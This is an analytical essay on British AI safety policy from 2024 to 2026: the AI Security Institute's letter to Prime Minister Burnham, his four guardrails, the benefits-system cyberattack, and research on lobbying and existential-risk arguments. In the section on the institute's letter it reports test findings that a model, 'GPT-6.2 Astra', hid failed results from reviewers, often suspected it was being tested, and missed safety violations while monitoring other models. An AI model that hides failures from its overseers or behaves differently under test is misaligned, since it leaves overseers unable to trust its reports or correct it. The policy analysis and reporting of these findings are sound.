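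The evidence about Washington is weaker because it rests on anonymous sources. One told the Guardian that a version of the bill was ready but that Trump's return had left it in doubt, because ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In this account, ministers' concerns about Washington and about investment were the same concern. The dates partly support this account. The bill missed its Christmas deadline after Trump had won the election but before he took office. The September deal came too late to have caused either delay, though ministers may already have been hoping for something like it.

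Copyright explains the second delay better. In spring 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose which works they had used for training, and ministers spent months resisting. Kyle combined copyright with safety, which turned a short bill about a few companies into a long one that musicians, publishers and the whole technology industry would fight over. I think investment and relations with Washington explain most of the first delay, and copyright explains a good part of the second.

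There is no sign that anyone persuaded Starmer the danger was small. His AI adviser, Jade Leung, was also the institute's chief technology officer. She said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond. Some in his party wanted him to go much further than the manifesto. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) asked Britain to lead negotiations for an international ban on developing superintelligence, but the campaigners could not offer him anything like £31 billion.

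Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed American banks in April 2026, changed the government's warnings but not its plans for a law. Eight days after Anthropic announced it, two of Starmer's ministers explained to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AI could now do work that once required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. They asked the companies that might be attacked, rather than those building the models, to respond.

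### Burnham's first months

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. He also abolished the science and technology department, and peers pressed his ministers to say what would happen to AI funding and strategy, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Campaigners quickly renewed their demands, and PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argued that even the creators of the most advanced systems might be unable to control them.

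In September Anthropic launched a version of Mythos without first giving it to the British institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about this in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would threaten human existence within ten years. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", a much narrower description. At the Labour conference later that month he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to develop a global code for AI.

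Narayan gave several different answers about legislation that autumn. In a letter to the MP Liam Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told the party conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer, told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, but no law forbids the training. A ban on developing models in Britain would also not affect the models Britons use, because companies train most of them in America. On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate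 wherever necessary".

### The weekend of 28 November

On Friday 27 November, the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, were attacked. The next day Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the days after. On Sunday the institute sent him its letter, and on Monday he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

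Burnham told the MPs that people in the labs had said "intervention is needed" and that "even they are becoming worried", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham was describing private conversations, but his account fits what Amodei had published that month. Sunak had also turned to Amodei, Hassabis and Altman in May 2023, before he had a testing institute, whereas Burnham could compare what the lab heads told him with his own officials' findings.

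The announcement took more than a weekend to prepare. Burnham said he had taken "considerable advice", and that while preparing for the G20 he had heard comments from several sources that pointed to a change of policy. On the same Monday, the institute published a long explanation of how AI builds AI, which it must have started earlier. Byrne's select committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks before, and Byrne thought Burnham's principles echoed it.

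### What the institute told him

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had advised Sunak on AI. He and the institute's research director wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which makes three main points: AI companies now use AI to build their next models, this appears to be speeding up development, and safety methods may not keep pace.

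The evidence for the first point is strong, though it comes from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of the figures. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development led by AI rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company uses its own product, at a value the company sets, so it is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's figure depends on what counts as "leading" a piece of work.

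The institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone, which had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every five months multiplies the length by 5.3 in a year, compared with 2.8 when it doubles every eight months.

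The third point, about safety methods, was the most worrying. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers want. They cited tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which hid failed results from reviewers and in 85 percent of runs suspected that it was being tested. According to Faisal, the model also missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51 percent when it could also read the written-out reasoning. If the reasoning persuades the reviewing model that nothing is wrong, labs cannot safely leave models to check each other's work.

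The authors "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also called it highly uncertain whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, the explanation published that Monday, adds that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. But the authors gave a reason not to wait for certainty. Self (2026), in *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’*, quotes their conclusion that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". The prime minister's own staff were now warning him of the problem that Bengio's report calls the "evidence dilemma".

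In places, Burnham sounded more certain than the letter. He told the MPs that AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes those words to the institute, but the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that they were his own comment between two quotations. He also said he did not want "to create a sense that all is doom", and he talked about significant harm rather than extinction, which Sunak had mentioned openly in 2023.

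### The four guardrails

Burnham wants other governments to agree on four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The institute had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to guarantee what his first guardrail requires. A government could treat that guardrail as an aim for researchers, or as a reason not to build the most powerful systems until they meet it. Burnham did not say which he meant. The third guardrail is more practical. He suggested that the experts be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", as Amodei had proposed earlier in the month.

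The fourth may cause the most trouble abroad. Burnham told the MPs that developers should concentrate powerful models in the hands of good actors. That is hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights, and India and China, both G20 members, favour open models. Narayan had said in October that openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI when he hosts them in November 2027, but he conceded that the world could not wait until then. At the rate the institute measured in February, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete alone would grow at least fivefold before the leaders met. The institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

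### The attack on the benefits system

The DWP took services offline as a precaution. Burnham said that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence anyone had taken personal data, but people could not make new claims or update existing ones online. When he spoke, officials had not yet established who was responsible.

His evidence that the attackers used AI was the "speed and nature" of their activity. He first said that this indicated the use of AI tools, and a few sentences later that the government was "confirming" it. In its written statement, his office used the weaker word "suggested". Fast, wide-ranging activity is a reasonable clue, but ordinary automated tools can also be fast, and the investigation had only begun. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.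 Some of that increase could have come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

The attack probably did not cause the change of policy. Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 two months earlier, and the new money was in a Budget that ministers must have settled before the attack. It did lead directly to several decisions about computer security: an investigation, a review of lessons from the DWP and a check of every department's defences. It also gave Burnham an example that voters could understand. On 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks, Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

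Still, criminals or spies using AI as a tool are a different danger from the one in the institute's letter. Stronger defences at the DWP would help against attackers and might limit the damage from an AI agent that broke in by itself, but they would not keep a lab in control of its own model. By presenting the two dangers together, Burnham made the less familiar one easier to believe. However, a government could easily spend money on stopping attackers and feel that it had dealt with both.

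### Who has to do what

None of the four guardrails is binding, and the compact does not yet exist. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, so even a signed compact would probably have no legal force. Companies can refuse the institute's offer to evaluate their models. Burnham will chair a new AI cabinet committee, which can settle disputes between ministers and commit them to a common policy but has no authority over developers.

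The funding consists of £500 million from the Budget and £200 million from the last spending review, according to Burnham's office. The £500 million also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the statement gives no figure for the institute's testing. The institute is already well funded for its field. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the yearly budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million, an eighth of the British figure.

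The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will bind companies once Parliament passes it. It sets stricter rules for essential services such as energy and water, extends those rules to data centres and firms that run other organisations' computers, and requires the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Most of these organisations are potential victims of AI-assisted attacks. The government promised only to review whether its own services, such as those of the Department for Work and Pensions, should follow the same rules.

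The bill may yet apply to AI labs. In October, the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to an opinion article by Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith objected to how much discretion the clause would give ministers. If Parliament passed such a clause, Britain could demand the access that labs now grant voluntarily. Burnham's office did not mention the clause when it described the bill on 30 November.

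### Could Britain enforce a law against American labs?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's answer in broadcast interviews on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away", according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Britain depends on the best American models, and Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports his warning that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed its own law. Reynolds preferred to leave AI to the regulators of each industry and rejected compulsory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

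Reynolds is right that Parliament cannot stop a lab in California from training a dangerous model. Britain's dependence is also real. It lost access to two of Anthropic's models in June on Washington's orders, and to pre-release testing of another in September. However, the American government seems to have caused both losses, and neither was a company's response to a British rule. The European Union has had binding duties for the largest models since August 2025, and the American labs still sell there.

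A country can also set conditions for selling products made abroad, as it does with foreign medicines. A lab that ignored British rules would risk fines on its British business. Parliament has more influence over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its staff in London. The companies could still decide that the British market was too small to justify complying, which is a good reason to copy rules they already follow elsewhere.

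Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with Burnham's third guardrail. The prime minister asked the world to let independent experts check how developers manage risks, and six days later his business secretary declined to require a check before release in Britain. The two statements are compatible if the government wants all countries to adopt such a rule together. But Britain would argue for the rule more convincingly if it already had one.

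Before Burnham's statement, Ritchie had argued that the new government should keep the 2024 promise. He conceded that the original case for it relied heavily on abilities that AI did not yet have, but said Mythos had since shown that they were real. Burnham's ministers have not formally abandoned the promise, though Reynolds's arguments would count against almost any such law. Liam Byrne asked Burnham whether the labs would accept his principles, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the labs were worried and wanted guardrails, but he did not report a commitment from any of them.

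### Will Washington agree?

Trump had posted in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and at Shenzhen he opposed global rules. The G20 works by consensus, so he alone could block the compact. Burnham seems to have chosen his words with this in mind. He called the four principles the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and credited the word "guardrails" to Trump.

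Congress may become more helpful than the White House. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If one passed, Britons would get some of the protection Starmer had promised them, but they would have had no say in the law.

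Burnham also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which few could build themselves. That offer depends on American labs continuing to share their models, and the Trump administration had reportedly asked them not to share them until October. Trump could probably sign a compact that only restated the four guardrails without changing anything he does, since the September accord already promises internal controls and outside auditors. He would find it much harder to accept one that let foreign experts work inside American labs.

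## Studies of how existential-risk arguments and lobbying affect decisions

Nobody can tell from a single case like Andy Burnham's whether the lab heads or his own scientists influenced him more, or whether he would have said the same without either. An experiment could answer such questions by giving similar people different arguments, but no head of government appears to have taken part in one about AI. Researchers have instead studied members of the public, American state legislators, letters to regulators, and people who play presidents in games.

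### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the Bletchley summit said talk of speculative catastrophes was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with a few lines of text each, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious each outcome would be.

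The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests that the headlines distracted them from those harms. But this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction.

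A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a testing institute has to choose what its staff will work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says the experiments count against the idea that individuals are easily distracted but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Some decisions made in 2025 and 2026 look like distraction at the institutional level. Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit when it changed its name, and the European Union postponed its rules on AI in hiring and education while keeping those on the largest models. But the US government disliked work on bias, and European companies had asked for a delay to both sets of rules, so both decisions can be explained without concern about extinction. Researchers could compare budgets and parliamentary debates from before and after 2023,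 but nobody seems to have published such a study.

### What gets a lawmaker's attention

The best experiment on politicians, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each of the six versions of the email told a story, gave expert information or merely described the think tank, and stressed either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the stories, which included America's growing competition with China and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers then counted who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

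In Schiff and Schiff's experiment with emails to state legislators, stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the plain description and expert information raised it by 28 percent, which they treat as equally effective. Competition and ethics did equally well with both parties. This counts against the view that the race with China has a natural advantage with politicians, though a president, unlike a state legislator, is responsible for national defence. A click also shows only interest. None of the emails mentioned extinction, and apparently nobody has repeated the experiment with one that does.

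Legislators may also be easier to persuade before their parties have taken sides. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states and studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. At first, members of both parties often deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and proposals moved from soft measures to firm rules. Only about 2 percent of the offices contacted answered the survey, so the case studies deserve more weight than the survey percentages.

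The closest thing to a test of extinction arguments on politicians is a British campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. ControlAI briefs lawmakers individually and asks them to sign a statement that mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign something that mentioned extinction. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that about 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

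The word did not frighten these politicians away, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email. The campaign also had no control group, such as half of the politicians getting a briefing about fraud or job losses instead. lgonza discloses belonging to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

The signatures have led to debates and draft laws, but not yet to a law. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with ControlAI's help. He also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had written, but bills of this type very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In October the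 government reportedly proposed its own clause for the cyber security bill, on inspecting AI companies. It may have taken the idea from the MPs, but there is no public evidence of this.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argue that jobs, relationships and mental health move the public more than extinction does. They work for organisations that want to mobilise people about AI, which gives them a reason to look for the most effective messages. If they and ControlAI are both right, a politician can be persuaded of the extinction risk in a private meeting and still find that the issue wins few votes.

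### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what officials consider), 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, nine control of information, seven influence over the media, and seven the prestige that makes officials defer to a company. The experts feared that such influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. Because these counts reflect experts' beliefs, agenda-setting may come first because it is the most effective method or because it is the easiest to notice.

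Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of what they class as capture. The most common kinds were shaping the public story about AI and evading or contesting laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Extinction is not among those three, which suggests that companies and friendly governments mostly rely on other arguments. The study covers only instances of capture, so it doesn't measure how often companies try and fail, as Nvidia did when it opposed Biden's last chip rule.

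*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments that organisations and individuals sent to American federal agencies in 40 consultations related to AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture regulators through comments alone, although other scholars had argued that companies can gain an advantage over regulators by submitting large amounts of technical material.

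Citing a lot of evidence does not guarantee influence, however. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies mention comments, including ones they reject, to protect themselves in court. But other research has found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final federal rules.

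Anyone can read written comments, but the contacts that seem to have mattered most to Sunak and Trump were meetings and telephone calls. British ministers have to disclose some of theirs. lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and others in favour of the technology from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department then responsible for AI, industry had 8.7 meetings for every one with anyone else. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all the non-industry groups together had 28. ControlAI had about one meeting across all departments. lgonza concedes that ministers are supposed to meet companies and that the records do not show what anyone asked for. The records do show whom ministers routinely hear from, which may matter more than any single request.

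American figures are larger but harder to interpret. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024. Amazon employed 126 of them, but it has many interests besides AI, including warehouses and delivery. OpenAI's 18 lobbyists are probably a better guide to the scale of AI lobbying. García Martínez also reports that technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million before the 2026 congressional elections to unseat politicians who did not sufficiently support AI development. The money was to go through two super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates.

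Spending does not guarantee results. Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in early 2026 as it had a year earlier, but in June the Commerce Department made it withdraw its newest models. Adding up companies' budgets also exaggerates the industry's influence, because the companies want different things. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and opposes the super PACs.

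Scholars disagree about whether companies want new rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that frightened lawmakers who know little about a technology turn to the dominant companies for expertise, and that those companies then shape the law to suit themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns of regulatory capture, but observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep competitors out. A good test would compare companies' written proposals with the final text of laws and orders, and check how many of those proposals were already in the government's plans. No such study of national leaders' AI decisions appears to exist.

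### Who pays for the safety side

Safety groups have wealthy backers too. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December it reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year, had helped draft Biden's safety order. In 2024 Politico reported that Vitalik Buterin had given the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $660 million. That is more than three times the super PACs' target, although the institute can spread it over many years and also works on other dangers, such as nuclear weapons.

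The fellowships show how hard it is to separate help from influence. Congress has few technical staff, and Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in government so that officials depend less on companies. A fellow paid by a foundation worried about catastrophe provides that expertise, but may also bring the foundation's view of what is urgent. By the standard Wei and colleagues apply to companies, this could count as agenda-setting. Defenders usually reply that safety donors do not sell the product they want the government to regulate, but this is only partly true of Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic.

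Most research on how AI safety funders influence policy has been done by journalists rather than scholars. Wei and colleagues asked only about industry, as did Birhane and colleagues, so there is no comparable list of how safety funders shape policy. As a result, academic support for the claim that companies have captured AI policy is easy to find, but there is little academic evidence for or against the same claim about safety groups.

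### What people do when they play national leaders

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides what its researchers will work on, without knowing the other teams' choices. The facilitator then works out the results, taking account of each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game, roughly AGI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe, and safety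 research improves the odds.

The companies almost always raced if everyone could see their research. They spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. Governments mostly reacted to problems that the previous generation of AI had caused. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the side ahead to stop it from finishing. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology together, and at least one team usually broke it in secret.

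No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about the danger. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of effective altruists, who tend to worry about AI more than most people do. Stopping early was apparently easier than holding back a finished system, since some teams did agree to pause before anyone reached AGI. Those games often went better.

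These games are weak evidence about how presidents would decide. Players suffer no real harm if they wipe out humanity, and those who hold back on the last turn have no later turn in which to benefit. They also have no voters or staff, and nobody like Susie Wiles who can revive an order after they have dropped it. Most games took place in Europe, in North America or online, so the finding that players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States mainly reflects how Westerners imagine China.

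Some of the outcomes also come from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so it is less surprising that governments fell behind. The three facilitators helped invent the game, judged the players' moves, and wrote up their own impressions. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and the game was mainly meant to teach players about the risks, not to predict what governments will do.

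According to a footnote, early versions of the game included teams with no advanced AI research and no authority over the companies doing it. These teams had very little to do and hardly affected the outcome, so the designers removed them. Their position resembles that of most of the G7 at Evian. Because the game had no allies in it by 2020, it cannot test whether allies could restrain a race.

Newer exercises have the same problem. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, its widely read 2025 scenario. But the scenario is a story the group chose, and it does not report how often players took each action.

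### The dispute over existential framing

Critics of the existential-risk framing say that it distracts from present harms. They also say that it suits the largest companies, since it makes their products sound immensely powerful and invites rules that only they can afford to follow. Other criticisms are that it gives security agencies more power and that it feeds an arms race, because a technology that could end the world sounds like one that a rival must not get first. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, found several who were more worried about near-term harms than extinction. The panel ranked the concentration of power in a few companies as one of the two most important emerging issues.

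Defenders reply that leaders should hear about a danger if it is real, whoever benefits. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called such talk "fearmongering", argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the critics' case and questions whether talk of existential risk distracts people or feeds investment. Campaigners such as García Martínez add that most politicians had never heard the argument and that many acted once they had.

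Researchers have directly tested only the claim about distraction, and the results for ordinary people went against it. A statement signed by British legislators gives a little support to the claim that extinction arguments make leaders act, but no experiment on anyone with the power to issue an order supports it. Researchers could test this claim on legislators fairly cheaply using Schiff and Schiff's method.

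The critics have identified a real tendency in how security agencies gain power, but the evidence does not tie it firmly to talk of extinction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who fear an AI catastrophe, recommend that governments treat AI as comparable in importance to national security and prepare options for nationalising AI companies "with very short notice". Anyone worried about concentrated power has good reason to object to that. But Trump gave the National Security Agency its role in testing models because of hacking, so security agencies can evidently gain power over AI without help from people who fear extinction.

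The critics' claim that warnings of extinction fuel an arms race is the hardest to test. In the games, players who took the danger seriously raced anyway, but the rules pushed them to. In Washington, the people who talk most about beating China are often those who dismiss the risk of extinction, which counts against the claim. But officials may also have learned from the warnings how powerful AI could become. Historians would need the internal papers of several governments to know whether the warnings contributed to a race.
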